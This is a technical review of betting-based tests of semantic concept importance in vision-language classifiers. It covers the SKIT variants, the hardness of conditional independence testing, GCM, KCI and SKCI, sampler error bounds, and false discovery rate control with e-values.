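In the dog example, take a photograph with a tail and a stick, and let $S$ contain only "tail". An embedding that matches on both concepts scores 0.9 with probability 0.94, and one that matches on the tail alone scores 0.9 with probability 0.71. The two scores differ in about 31% of rounds. In six of seven such rounds, the embedding that matches on both scores higher, and the bettor gradually learns to bet on it.

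The test can detect a concept that lowers the output as well as one that raises it, because $\rho_t$ adapts to the direction of the difference. A linear kernel can work, since a difference in average output is often enough to reject the null hypothesis, but this kernel would miss a concept that changes only the spread of the outputs.

In the digit task, Teneggi and Sulam tested whether the number of green fives in an image mattered given the number of orange threes, with up to 400 rounds per test. For images with one or two orange threes, the test rejected in nearly all 100 repetitions. For images with none, where the null hypothesis is true, it controlled its error rate with both kernels. They also applied Grad-CAM, which highlights the pixels most relevant to an output, and it highlighted only the red threes in every case. A user could not learn from such a heat map that the count of red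 threes depends on other digits.

For real concepts, fixing one more value nearly always changes the distribution of outputs slightly, so the maximum number of rounds partly determines which concepts count as important.

### Drawing concept values and embeddings

Outside synthetic data nobody knows the distributions that c-SKIT and x-SKIT draw from. Teneggi and Sulam estimate them from a collection of $n$ images with known embeddings and concept values. For c-SKIT, they give image $i$ in the collection a weight that shrinks with its distance from the current photograph on the other concepts,

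$$w_i = \phi\left(\frac{\lVert z_{-j}^{(i)} - z_{-j} \rVert}{\nu}\right),$$

where $\phi$ is the standard normal density and $\nu$ is a bandwidth. To draw a replacement value, the sampler picks an image at random in proportion to the weights, takes its value for the tested concept and adds a little normal noise. If the current photograph has high values for "tail" and "paws", the new value for "stick" will usually come from another photograph with high values for both.

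The bandwidth determines how similar the chosen images have to be. Teneggi and Sulam set it through the effective number of images,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which equals 2,000 if, for example, 2,000 images have equal weight and the rest have none. They used 2,000 in all their experiments with real photographs, so that the sampler relies on the same number of images for every concept.

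This is a loose match. One of their datasets, Imagenette, has 9,469 training images, so each draw comes from the equivalent of about a fifth of them. As $n_{\text{eff}}$ grows, the weights even out until the other concepts no longer affect the draw. A much smaller $n_{\text{eff}}$ would give a closer match but leave few images to draw from, because hardly any image is similar on all 19 other concepts. A poor match can also break the test's error guarantee.

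The sampler for x-SKIT first draws values for the concepts that are not fixed, using the same weighting method. In an extra step, it then finds the real image in the collection whose concept values are closest to the complete list and returns that image's embedding. The head therefore receives only embeddings of real images, which avoids the problem that Burns and colleagues had with unrealistic fills. But the nearest image may not match well on the tested concept, because the distance covers all the concepts on the list. The groups with and without the concept would then look more alike than they should, and the test would lose power.

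The sampler adds to the computing time, which otherwise grows with the square of the number of rounds, as it does for SKIT. Sampling takes longer for c-SKIT, which needs a new conditional distribution for every photograph, than for x-SKIT, which fixes the same values throughout. A trained generative model could draw samples faster, but the analyst would have to retrain it for every new list of concepts. With the weighting method, the analyst only has to project the stored embeddings onto different vectors.

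### Design of the experiments

Teneggi and Sulam tested eight vision-language models: three versions of CLIP, two of OpenCLIP (an open reproduction of CLIP), FLAVA, ALIGN and BLIP. Each classifier combined the model's image encoder with a linear head built from the text embeddings of phrases such as "A photo of a zebra". They used Gaussian kernels and a significance level of 0.05, with a correction for testing many concepts. They repeated every test 100 times on fresh samples and ranked the concepts by average rejection time.

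They compared the rankings from different models with a version of Kendall's tau that penalises disagreements near the top of the list more heavily. Kendall's tau is a rank correlation that runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Where annotations existed, they also computed an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of concepts classified as important that are present according to the annotations) and recall (the share of present concepts that the method classifies as important).

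The table gives averages over models. The x-SKIT results are for sets $S$ with one concept. The baseline is the post-hoc concept bottleneck model, with concepts ranked by the size of their weights.

| Dataset | Method | F1 | Rank agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AwA2 (animals) | SKIT | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| AwA2 (animals) | c-SKIT | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| AwA2 (animals) | Bottleneck model | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| CUB (birds) | x-SKIT | 0.93 | 0.81 |
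| Imagenette (objects) | SKIT | – | 0.51 |
| Imagenette (objects) | c-SKIT | – | 0.54 |
| Imagenette (objects) | Bottleneck model | – | 0.45 |
| Imagenette (objects) | x-SKIT | – | 0.59 |

### Animals with attributes

AwA2 contains 37,322 photographs of 50 animal species. Its annotations list 85 attributes by species, so every zebra photograph counts as having stripes. Teneggi and Sulam took the ten species the models classified best and tested 20 attributes for each, the ten most frequent and ten chosen at random from those the species lacks. They used samples of 400 photographs for SKIT and 800 for c-SKIT.

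To compute the F1 score, Teneggi and Sulam counted each method's ten highest-ranked attributes as important. They explain in *Testing Semantic Importance via Betting*, the conference version of the paper, that they chose this rule because, for most attributes, the tests rejected the null hypothesis at a rate above the significance level. The F1 score therefore evaluates the ranking and does not measure whether the tests' decisions were right.

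With ten attributes chosen and ten present, precision and recall are equal, so the F1 score is the share of the top ten that the species has. A random ranking would score 0.50 on average. SKIT's 0.65 means that six or seven of its top ten were present, while c-SKIT and the bottleneck model did only slightly better than chance. Calling all 20 attributes important would have scored 0.67, with perfect recall and a precision of one half.

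Scores also differed widely between models, which the average does not show. SKIT scored 0.75 with two of the CLIP models but only 0.55 with one version of OpenCLIP, where c-SKIT scored 0.56 and the bottleneck model 0.53.

A perfect test probably wouldn't score much higher. Teneggi and Sulam expect attributes that a species lacks to be irrelevant to the prediction, but their null hypothesis doesn't imply this. Among photographs of many species, spots are good evidence that an animal is a giraffe or a dalmatian and therefore not a zebra. The output for "zebra" should then depend on "spots", and correctly rejecting the null hypothesis would lower the method's score. Their tests are two-sided, so they treat evidence against a class the same as evidence for it.

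Some of the attributes, such as "old world", "hibernate" and "strain teeth", are also hard to see in a photograph. It's unclear what a text encoder's vector for "old world" measures in a picture of a tiger. The published list for dalmatians is identical to the one for elephants and marks "tusks" and "tough skin" as present. This may be only a copying error in the table, but if the experiment used the same list, one of the ten species had the wrong annotations.

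c-SKIT rejected less often and later than SKIT. Teneggi and Sulam attribute this to conditional dependence being a stronger requirement. Low power could also explain it, because the concept lists include near-duplicates such as "meat" and "meat teeth".

### Birds with human labels

CUB has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, each annotated by humans for 312 attributes. Teneggi and Sulam picked ten photographs from each of the ten best-classified species and used x-SKIT to test 14 attributes per photograph, seven present and seven absent. They chose present attributes that were much more common in the bird's species than in the whole dataset, and drew the absent ones at random. Each test had at most 200 rounds and used a randomly chosen set $S$ of one, two or four other attributes.

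The F1 score was 0.93 with one or two attributes in $S$ and 0.88 with four. Teneggi and Sulam expected this decline because each attribute adds less when more of the others are fixed. Rank agreement among the eight models was high, at 0.81 to 0.84.

This experiment used the human annotations as concept values instead of projections onto text embeddings. The annotations therefore served both as input to the test and as the standard for judging it. Because the values were all 0 or 1, the sampler was also simpler and could draw from the photographs that matched exactly. Teneggi and Sulam say they wanted to check the procedure itself and that general-purpose models may not recognize such fine-grained bird attributes. A user without annotations would have to rely on the models' own concept vectors or, as they suggest, ask a language model whether each attribute is present.

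The design also makes a high F1 score likely for almost any accurate classifier. Suppose 5% of photographs show an orange bill, and the average output for some species is $d$ higher for those photographs than for the rest. Fixing "orange bill" as present raises the average output by $0.95d$, while fixing it as absent lowers it by only $0.05d$. With 200 rounds, x-SKIT could easily detect the first change and miss the second. It would then tend to call present attributes important and absent ones unimportant, which raises the F1 score. Choosing present attributes that are typical of the species strengthens this tendency.

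A classifier that used only wings could produce the same result. If a species has both distinctive wings and an orange bill, such a classifier will give photographs with orange bills higher scores for that species. The annotations record what is in the picture, so agreement with them can't show which of those features the classifier used.

The rule for deciding which attributes were important also weakens the error guarantee. Teneggi and Sulam called an attribute important if the test rejected in more than 5% of its 100 repetitions, but the 5% error limit applies only to a single run of the test. If a test wrongly rejected exactly 5% of the time and the repetitions were independent, an irrelevant attribute would pass this threshold with probability 0.38. The real probability should be lower, because betting tests often have error rates below their level and the correction for testing many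 concepts makes them stricter.

### Objects without annotations

Imagenette is a set of 13,394 photographs from ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, such as "church" and "golf ball". It has no concept annotations, so this experiment could only compare models with each other. Teneggi and Sulam chose the concepts with SpLiCe, a method that describes CLIP embeddings with a few words. For the global tests, they used SpLiCe's top 20 words for the whole dataset, after removing any that overlapped with class names.

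For x-SKIT, Teneggi and Sulam tested two photographs per class. They took SpLiCe's top ten words for each photograph and added the four words that the bottleneck model ranked lowest. The rankings agreed less across models than they had for birds, at 0.59 with one concept in $S$ and 0.53 with four. Teneggi and Sulam attribute this to the concept values, which now came from each model's text encoder, and to the sampler, which had to approximate the conditional distribution. Most users would face these conditions, so the Imagenette figures are a better guide to performance in practice than the bird figures.

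They also compared which concepts tested as important for each model. With one concept in $S$, two models agreed on 71% of concepts on average. This figure depends on how many concepts test as important. If 70% of concepts tested as important for each of two models, independently, the models would agree on 58% of all concepts by chance.

Rank agreement was higher for the betting tests than for the bottleneck model on both AwA2 and Imagenette. Teneggi and Sulam take this to suggest that different models may depend on concepts in similar ways. However, similar outputs could explain much of the agreement. The models classified nearly all the photographs correctly on both datasets, so their outputs must largely follow the true class. Any concept related to the class will then be related to every model's output, even if the models recognise the class in different ways.

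Agreement across models is also weak evidence that a ranking is correct, since a method that listed the concepts alphabetically would agree perfectly across all eight. A stronger check would use classifiers trained to rely on different concepts, such as one that recognises cows by their shape and another that recognises them by the grass. A good test should rank the concepts differently for these two classifiers.

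## What happens when the conditional distribution is estimated

c-SKIT and x-SKIT control their error rates only if the replacement values and embeddings come from the right distributions, which analysts have to estimate from images. A test of conditional independence that needed no knowledge of these distributions would avoid the problem. For continuous data, no useful test of this kind exists.

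### The impossibility theorem

Suppose a test rejects with probability at most $\alpha$ under every continuous distribution in which $\hat{Y} \perp Z_j \mid Z_{-j}$. Shah and Peters (2018) proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that, at any sample size, the test also rejects with probability at most $\alpha$ under every continuous distribution in which $\hat{Y}$ and $Z_j$ are dependent given $Z_{-j}$. A 5% test with this guarantee therefore detects a real dependence at most 5% of the time, which is no better than ignoring the data and rejecting one hypothesis in twenty at random.

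The difficulty comes from fine details of the conditioning variable. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a variable $C$ whose thirtieth decimal place is the digit $D$. Two other variables, $A$ and $B$, each equal $D$ plus independent noise. In a sample, $A$ and $B$ look strongly dependent and $C$ looks irrelevant. But $C$ determines $D$, and once $D$ is known, $A$ gives no information about $B$, so the conditional null hypothesis is true. An analyst who doesn't know to check the thirtieth decimal place can't tell this case from one in which $A$ and $B$ remain dependent given $C$.

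The proof uses the same trick. Take any distribution with a real conditional dependence, round $Z_j$, and write the binary digits of the rounded value far down the binary expansion of $Z_{-j}$ (Shah and Peters also add a little noise to keep the distribution continuous). This changes the conditioning variable so little that the test nearly always reaches the same decision as on the original data. But the conditioning variable now contains the rounded $Z_j$, so the null hypothesis is true for the altered data. If the test rejected with probability above $\alpha$ on the original data, it would also wrongly reject with probability above $\alpha$ on the altered data.

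Collecting more photographs does not get around the theorem. He and Sutherland describe how Waudby-Smith, Kennedy and Ramdas extended it to sequential tests in 2026. A test that stays valid at every stopping time can't guarantee power above its level against all alternatives, however many observations it waits for before stopping.

The theorem requires a continuous conditioning variable. With two yes-or-no concepts, the analyst could sort the photographs into four groups and swap values within each group. With 19 such concepts there are 524,288 possible groups, and many photographs would be alone in theirs, with nothing to swap. Swapping is even harder when concept values are computed from embeddings, because hardly any two photographs share the same values.

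The model-X assumption avoids the theorem by narrowing the null hypothesis. The test has to be valid only for conditionally independent distributions in which $Z_j$ given $Z_{-j}$ follows the distribution that the analyst supplies.

### The cost of an imperfect sampler

In the invented dog photographs, sticks appear in 30% of those with both a tail and paws and in 5% of the others. Suppose the sampler draws "stick" at its overall frequency, 17.5%, regardless of tails and paws. Photographs that score 0.9 then have a real stick 30% of the time but a sampled one only 17.5% of the time. A test can detect this difference and reject the null hypothesis, although sticks have no effect on the score once tail and paws are fixed.

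Berrett, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders*, put a limit on the damage. Let $Q_*^n$ be the true distribution of the tested concept's values in all $n$ photographs, given the other concepts, and let $Q^n$ be the distribution that the sampler uses. The p-value of the conditional randomization test then satisfies

$$P(p \le \alpha) \le \alpha + E\left[d_{\text{TV}}(Q_*^n, Q^n)\right],$$

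where the total variation distance $d_{\text{TV}}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event. The argument is short. If the real values came from $Q^n$, the test would be exactly valid. Giving them their true distribution instead changes the probability of any event, including a rejection, by at most $d_{\text{TV}}$. The same reasoning applies to c-SKIT if the analyst fixes a maximum of $n$ rounds. The bound requires the analyst to estimate the sampler without using the concept values and outputs under test.

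The distance covers the whole sample, so small errors add up. Pinsker's inequality gives a way to compute a limit:

$$d_{\text{TV}}(Q_*^n, Q^n) \le \sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^n \text{KL}_i}.$$

Here $\text{KL}_i$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence for photograph $i$, which measures how far apart two distributions are. For two normal distributions with the same variance and means $\delta$ standard deviations apart, it equals $\delta^2/2$.

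Suppose the sampler's mean is wrong by 0.02 standard deviations in each of 800 photographs, the number Teneggi and Sulam used for c-SKIT on animals. Each divergence is 0.0002 and their sum is 0.16, so the excess Type I error can be as high as $\sqrt{0.08} \approx 0.28$. To lower this limit to 0.01, the mean would have to be accurate to about 0.0007 standard deviations. Estimating even a single average that precisely takes about two million images.

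This is an upper bound, and the actual excess can be smaller. The exact total variation distance in the example is 0.22. Berrett and colleagues prove that with many redraws the excess can come close to this distance, but only for the worst combination of statistic and level. At the 0.05 level, the worst statistic gives a Type I error of 0.14. The correlation between concept and output, a more ordinary statistic, would show no excess, because adding a constant to every concept value doesn't change a correlation. The relative increase is larger at stricter thresholds. At a Bonferroni threshold of 0.0025, the worst Type I error is 0.0125, five times the target.

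Simulations by Berrett and colleagues show how loose the bound can be. They tested 50 observations with 20 conditioning variables, using the correlation as the statistic, and estimated the sampler's linear model from $N$ separate observations. With $k$ coefficients to estimate, Pinsker's inequality allows the Type I error to exceed its nominal level by roughly $\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{nk/N}$, which is still 0.7 at $N = 500$, but the actual error was very close to 5% as soon as $N$ exceeded 50. Assuming the wrong kind of model did more harm. When the true relationship was curved and the sampler assumed a straight line, the error rate rose with the curvature.

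*Domain-Adapted Diffusion Models for Conditional Independence Testing* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler but looser bound, which multiplies the average distance for one observation by $n$. In the example above, the distance for one photograph is about 0.008, and multiplying it by 800 gives 6.4, which is no limit on a probability because it is greater than 1. The bound approaches zero only if the distance for one observation shrinks faster than $1/n$. The paper notes that the error of even simple parametric estimates usually shrinks only as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$, and that of flexible generative models more slowly.

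One proposal is to train the sampler on additional data from other sources, with more weight on sources that resemble the target. This suits concept tests because training the sampler requires only images and their concept values. However, the concepts must be related in the same way across sources. For example, indoor pet portraits would give a poor estimate of how often a dog with visible paws is carrying a stick in the target data.

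Another option is to make the test less sensitive to the sampler. Berrett and colleagues' conditional permutation test shuffles the observed concept values among the photographs instead of drawing new ones, and uses the estimated distribution only to determine which shuffles are likely. The overall spread of values therefore stays the same even if the estimate is wrong. With a misspecified model, this test often had a much lower Type I error than the conditional randomization test, and only slightly lower power.

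### The generalized covariance measure

The generalized covariance measure (GCM) of Shah and Peters uses regression to test conditional independence without drawing any replacement values.

1. Predict the tested concept's value from the other concepts, and call the error of this prediction in photograph $i$ $e_i$.
2. Predict the classifier's output from the other concepts, and call its error $r_i$.
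3. Multiply the two errors to get $R_i = e_i r_i$.
4. With $\bar{R}$ the mean of these products and $\hat{\sigma}_R$ their standard deviation, compute
$$T = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,\bar{R}}{\hat{\sigma}_R}$$
and reject at the 0.05 level if $|T|$ is above 1.96.

If the null hypothesis is true and the predictions are accurate enough, $T$ approximately follows a standard normal distribution in large samples. The main condition is that the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors, measured against the true conditional averages, shrinks faster than $1/n$. This holds, for example, if both errors shrink slightly faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$, which many regression methods achieve when the relationships are smooth.

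This test tolerates estimation error much better than one that relies on a sampler, because the errors of its two regressions are multiplied together. Suppose both regressions are off by 0.1 standard deviations in each of 800 photographs. In the worst case, this shifts $T$ by $\sqrt{800} \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \approx 0.28$, which raises the Type I error from 5% to about 6%. If a sampler's mean were off by 0.1 standard deviations, the Type I error of a randomization test would rise to 88% with the worst choice of statistic.

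The condition is also relatively easy to meet in concept tests. A classifier produces an output for any image, so the analyst can fit both regressions on as many unlabelled images as the encoder can process.

GCM can still fail, as the impossibility theorem implies. Shah and Peters simulated two variables that share a rapidly oscillating dependence on a third but are otherwise independent. At sample sizes of 100, 1,000 and 10,000, they could always make the oscillation fast enough that the regressions failed to capture it and the test rejected too often. But GCM gives the analyst an assumption that is easier to judge, because it concerns how well two regressions predict.

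GCM can also miss a real dependence, because it measures the covariance between concept and output given the other concepts, averaged over all photographs. If a stick raises the score for "dog" outdoors and lowers it by a similar amount indoors, the effects cancel and the test has no power. This can't happen if the concept values and the output are jointly normal, because a zero covariance between the prediction errors then implies conditional independence. GCM may therefore be enough for a linear head with roughly normal embeddings.

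Testing the prediction errors for full independence to remove the blind spot creates false rejections. Shah and Peters give the example of two variables, each equal to a third variable $Z$ multiplied by its own independent noise. Both have large errors when $Z$ is far from zero, so the sizes of their errors are related even though the variables are independent given $Z$.

### Kernel tests and regression errors

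The kernel conditional independence test (KCI) can detect effects that cancel on average. In its simplest version, it compares every pair of photographs $i$ and $l$ by multiplying their values of $R$ and weighting the result by how similar the photographs are on the other concepts:

$$\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \ne l} k\big(z_{-j}^{(i)}, z_{-j}^{(l)}\big)\, R_i R_l.$$

In the stick example, $R$ tends to be positive outdoors and negative indoors. If "outdoors" is one of the other concepts, the $R$ values of two similar photographs tend to have the same sign and so a positive product, and the effects no longer cancel. If $k$ is 1 for every pair, the formula is nearly the square of $\bar{R}$, so He and colleagues describe GCM as almost a special case of KCI. The full version also uses kernels for the output and the tested concept. With Gaussian kernels throughout, the population value is zero only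 under conditional independence.

He and his colleagues wanted to know why such tests so often give false rejections in practice, even when no one has deliberately hidden information in distant decimal places. They show that a KCI test using exact conditional averages can be valid at every sample size and detect any dependence given enough data, so the difficulty lies entirely in estimating those averages.

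Regression errors tend to be smooth. If a regression overestimates the output for one photograph of a dog on a lawn, it probably does the same for similar photographs. When both regressions have such errors, similar photographs will have values of $R$ that are wrong in the same direction. The products of these values then tend to be positive, even though the null hypothesis is true. This bias does not shrink as the analyst tests more photographs, but the usual rejection threshold falls in proportion to $1/n$. If the regressions stay fixed, a large enough test sample will almost certainly produce a false rejection, even if the regressions were fitted on separate data.

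The width of the kernel for the other concepts involves a trade-off. He and colleagues simulated two variables whose conditional covariance follows a sine wave, positive for some values of the conditioning variable and negative for others. A very wide kernel missed the dependence for the same reason as GCM, and a very narrow one left too few comparable pairs. They propose choosing the width that maximises the estimated power. But when there is no real dependence, this rule tends to pick the width at which the regression errors look most like dependence. With 200 training observations, some widths produced far too many false rejections, while with 1,000 the error rate stayed under control at every width.

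In another simulation with several conditioning variables, the Type I error rate was 0.21 when the same variable affected both the averages and the dependence, and 0.10 when different variables affected them. The usual target is 0.05.

### Betting on prediction errors

SKCI, a sequential test by He and Sutherland, is a betting version of KCI. Its payoff is the average KCI term between a new batch of observations and the earlier ones, divided by the average term among the earlier ones so that weak dependences still give sizeable payoffs.

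The divided payoff can fall below −1, which could make the bettor's wealth negative. He and Sutherland therefore raise any lower value to −1. This truncation makes the bet slightly favourable under the null hypothesis, so they first subtract a small shift. If the payoff has a standard normal distribution under the null, truncating it at −1 raises its average from zero to 0.083. A bettor who stakes half her wealth each round would then gain about 4% per round on average, even though the null is true. Subtracting 0.10 before truncating brings the average back to zero.

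In practice, the test computes the shift from a normal approximation with mean zero and a spread estimated from the previous batch. The test first bets on each batch, then uses it to set the shift for the next batch, and then adds it to the training data for the regressions.

This correction is only approximate. He and Sutherland prove that the probability of a false rejection within $T$ rounds is at most

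$$\alpha \exp\left(\sum_{t=1}^T \lambda_t U_t\right),$$

where $\lambda_t$ is the fraction staked and $U_t$ is an upper limit on the average payoff under the null hypothesis. One part of $U_t$ is proportional to the product of the two regression errors, as in GCM. The other parts come from the normal approximation and the estimated spread, and they grow as a small constant $\varepsilon$ in the payoff's denominator gets smaller. With the values used in the experiments, batches of 20 and $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, one part alone exceeds ten billion for a kernel with a maximum of 1. The formula shows where errors come from, but it guarantees nothing at these settings, so the case for SKCI rests on its experiments.

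He and Sutherland compared SKCI with three other betting tests (e-CRT, DAVT and EC2ST), all of which compare real observations with ones that contain a redrawn value. They varied how much information the tests had about the conditional distribution.

- **Known exactly.** On the simpler synthetic data, all four tests controlled the Type I error. SKCI had the highest power when the strength of the dependence varied with the conditioning variable.
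- **Estimated in advance from 3,000 observations.** Some of the other tests began to reject true null hypotheses too often, and others lost power. SKCI stayed stable on the same data.
- **Learned during the test.** The differences were largest here. In one task, the question was whether a full image reveals more about an object's shape than a crop does. When the crop already contained the whole object, so that the null hypothesis was true, the other tests soon rejected in almost every run, while SKCI did so much less often.

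They also tested whether car insurance prices depend on a neighbourhood's minority status, given the drivers' risk. To create a true null hypothesis, they shuffled prices among drivers with similar risk. DAVT and EC2ST still rejected it nearly every time. SKCI and e-CRT kept their error rates low, but e-CRT had little power on the real prices.

If the estimation error persists, a sequential test has more chances to reject wrongly the longer it runs. In longer runs on synthetic data, however, most of SKCI's false rejections came early and their number then levelled off, probably because the regressions kept improving. Adding 0.1 to the shift seems a worthwhile precaution, since it lowered the Type I error further with almost no loss of power.

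### How far off the concept samplers may be

c-SKIT was not part of this comparison, but it also relies on redrawn values. A simple model suggests how well its sampler can work on Imagenette, where Teneggi and Sulam set it to use the equivalent of 2,000 of the 9,469 training images. Suppose all concept values are normal with the same variance, the other concepts are independent of each other, and the tested concept's average is a weighted sum of them. For a typical photograph, the drawn values then follow the other concepts with only part of the true strength.

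| Number of other concepts | Share of the true dependence that the sampler keeps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 94% |
| 5 | 50% |
| 19 | 25% |

The share falls because close matches are rarer on longer lists. If 19 other concepts explain half the variance of the tested one, the sampler's mean is typically off by about 0.75 conditional standard deviations, nearly forty times the error in the example with Pinsker's inequality. Real concept values are correlated, so they behave like a smaller number of independent values. This should make the matches closer, but the error is still unlikely to be negligible.

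A mismatch of this kind can cause false rejections regardless of the classifier's output. If the drawn values of "stick" are less closely related to "tail" and "paws" than the real values are, the triples that c-SKIT compares will differ. On the animal photographs, c-SKIT rejected less often than the unconditional test, so it may have had too little power to detect the mismatch, but that would not make its rejections more trustworthy.

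x-SKIT usually conditions on fewer concepts, which allows closer matches, but it can fail in a similar way. Suppose the analyst fixes "tail" and "paws" and tests "stick". If the matching is loose, some of the sampled photographs show no paws. Requiring a stick as well makes paws more common, which raises the average score, and "stick" then appears important. The bird experiment largely avoided this problem because its yes-or-no annotations allowed exact matches.

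### Checks an analyst can run

The simplest check for c-SKIT is to replace every output with the same constant. A constant is independent of everything, so the null hypothesis is true and the test can exceed its error rate only because of the sampler.

A simulated null hypothesis is more realistic:

1. Keep the real concept values and fit a regression that predicts the classifier's output from the other concepts.
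2. Create an artificial output for each photograph by adding a randomly chosen prediction error to the regression's prediction. The tested concept then has no effect on it beyond the other concepts.
3. Run the complete test with the same sampler, kernel and maximum number of rounds.
4. Repeat with fresh photographs and new artificial outputs, and count the rejections.

Checking whether an estimated conditional distribution inflates the Type I error takes many simulation runs. In *Valid Feature-Level Inference for Tabular Foundation Models via the Conditional Randomization Test*, Salem (2026) used a pretrained model for tabular data as the sampler and checked it on simulated data. The Type I error was 0.10 on a dataset with two nearly identical features, which Salem attributes to the sampler. But that rate comes from only two false rejections in 20 tests, with four irrelevant features tested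 in each of five repetitions. A valid test at the 5% level would produce two or more about a quarter of the time. With 500 independent runs, the standard error would be about one percentage point, small enough to distinguish 5% from 10%.

The analyst should also add a real effect of the tested concept to the artificial output and measure how often the test detects it. In another of Salem's datasets, the outcome depended on one of two nearly identical features. The test made no false rejections, but it never detected the relevant feature either.

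If the test fails these checks, the analyst can shorten the list of concepts or leave out photographs that have few close matches. Berrett and colleagues did the latter in a study of bicycle hire, where they kept only rides with plenty of data on the same route at a similar time of day. The selection should depend only on the other concepts, never on the output. The conclusion then covers only the photographs that remain.

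Simulated nulls can reveal a bad sampler, but passing them doesn't prove the sampler is good, because the test may still reject too often under some other null. It therefore makes sense to try several kinds of regression in step 1, including one that allows sharp changes. Running GCM on the same concepts is also useful, since its errors come from two regressions instead of a sampler. If c-SKIT rejects and GCM does not, the cause may be an effect that cancels on average or a fault in the sampler, and the check with constant outputs can help tell which.

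## Controlling errors over many concepts or network units

The tests described so far limit the error rate for one concept at a time, but analysts usually test several. The Benjamini–Hochberg rule keeps the false discovery rate (FDR) at or below a target if the p-values are independent or have a particular kind of positive dependence. If the p-values can depend on each other in any way, the FDR can be as high as $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/m$ times the target for $m$ concepts, which is about 3.6 times the target for 20 concepts. *False discovery rate control with e-values* (Wang and Ramdas, 2020) shows that a similar rule for e-values keeps the FDR at or below the target under any dependence, without a correction.

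### The e-BH procedure

Their rule, called e-BH, sorts the e-values from largest to smallest and finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th e-value is at least

$$\frac{m}{\alpha k}.$$

It then rejects the null hypotheses of the $k$ concepts with the largest e-values. Suppose an analyst tests five concepts at $\alpha = 0.05$.

| $k$ | $k$-th largest e-value | Threshold | Reached? |
|---|---|---|---|
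| 1 | 140 | 100 | yes |
| 2 | 60 | 50 | yes |
| 3 | 40 | 33.3 | yes |
| 4 | 22 | 25 | no |
| 5 | 3 | 20 | no |

The largest $k$ that meets the condition is 3, so the procedure rejects three hypotheses. The concept with an e-value of 22 would have passed a single test at the 0.05 level, which requires an e-value of at least 20.

If the procedure rejects $R$ hypotheses, each of them has an e-value $E_j$ of at least $m/(\alpha R)$, so $1/R \le \alpha E_j/m$. Each false rejection adds $1/R$ to the share of rejections that are false, and therefore adds at most $\alpha E_j/m$. When a null hypothesis is true, its e-value has an expected value of at most 1. If $m_0$ of the null hypotheses are true, the FDR is therefore at most $\alpha m_0/m$. This bound holds however the e-values depend on each other, because the proof only adds their expected values.

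The proof works for any procedure in which every rejected hypothesis has an e-value of at least $m/(\alpha R)$. Wang and Ramdas call such procedures self-consistent. An analyst can therefore, for example, look at the results for 20 concepts, drop the ones that seem uninteresting and apply the rule to the rest, as long as she keeps $m = 20$ in the thresholds.

If each imperfect e-value has an average of at most $1 + \epsilon$ under its null hypothesis, the FDR is at most $\alpha(1 + \epsilon)$. In a betting test with an imperfect sampler, though, $\epsilon$ can grow with the number of rounds. A bet that gains an average of 0.1% per round under the null hypothesis raises the expected wealth from 1 to 2.2 after 800 rounds, which raises the FDR limit from 0.05 to 0.11.

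The thresholds also affect when to stop betting. A single test can stop when its wealth reaches 20, but with 20 concepts the e-BH thresholds run from 400 down to 20. Wealth can at most double in a round, so a test that stops on reaching 20 ends with less than 40. If every test uses this stopping rule, e-BH rejects nothing unless at least 11 of the 20 concepts reach 20. The tests should keep running after their wealth passes 20.

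The analyst also has to decide which hypotheses to correct together as one list. Suppose she tests 20 concepts for each of ten classes and corrects within each class. If no concept matters and each class independently has a 5% chance of a false rejection, the chance of at least one false rejection in the study is 40%. Every rejection is false in this case, so the FDR of the combined list is also 40%. Correcting all 200 hypotheses as one list avoids this but raises the highest threshold to 4,000.

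### Averaging e-values

E-values can also control the FWER. The average of several e-values is an e-value for the hypothesis that all their null hypotheses are true. Ramdas and Wang describe a procedure that rejects a concept's null hypothesis only if every group of concepts containing it has an average e-value of at least $1/\alpha$. A false rejection therefore requires the group of all concepts with true null hypotheses to have an average e-value of at least $1/\alpha$, which happens with probability at most $\alpha$.

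In the example with five concepts, this procedure rejects the same three hypotheses as e-BH, so the analyst gets the stricter guarantee without losing any rejections. The lowest average for the concept with an e-value of 40 comes from pairing it with the 3, which gives 21.5, still above 20. When most concepts are unimportant, the averaging procedure usually rejects fewer hypotheses than e-BH. For example, if two e-values are 60 and the other three are close to zero, e-BH rejects two hypotheses, but the averaging procedure rejects none because the average of one 60 and the three small values is about 15.

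### The greedy post-processor

Teneggi and Sulam take their FDR guarantee from Wang and Ramdas, but they use a different procedure. Teneggi and Sulam start from the complete wealth processes of all $m$ tests and proceed greedily:

1. Find the concept whose wealth first reaches $m/\alpha$, and reject its null hypothesis.
2. Lower the threshold to $m/(2\alpha)$, find the remaining concept that reached it earliest, and reject that one too.
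3. Continue with $m/(3\alpha)$, $m/(4\alpha)$ and so on, and stop as soon as no remaining concept has reached the current threshold.

If wealth never falls, the greedy procedure also rejects three hypotheses in the example above. But it stops at the first threshold that no remaining concept reaches, whereas e-BH uses the last threshold that is met, even if earlier ones are not. Suppose all five e-values are 30. The fifth e-BH threshold is 20, so e-BH rejects all five hypotheses. The greedy procedure rejects none, because its first rejection requires a concept to reach 100. With 20 concepts, that first threshold would be 400, so the greedy procedure would reject nothing even if every concept had a wealth of 399.

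The greedy procedure also affects how concepts rank, because Teneggi and Sulam sort them by these adjusted rejection times. Suppose that, of five concepts, "tail" reaches 50 in round 130 and 100 in round 150, while "paws" reaches 50 in round 140 and 100 in round 170. The procedure selects "tail" first, with a time of 150, and then "paws", with a time of 140. "Paws" therefore ranks higher, although "tail" reached both levels sooner. Ranking by one threshold for all concepts would avoid this.

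### Looking back at earlier wealth

The greedy procedure effectively uses each test's running maximum, the highest wealth so far, so a concept counts as having reached a threshold even if its wealth has since collapsed. The guarantee for self-consistent procedures holds only for e-values, and a running maximum is not an e-value. Choe and Ramdas (2024) note in *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations* that the running maximum's expected value under the null hypothesis can tend to infinity.

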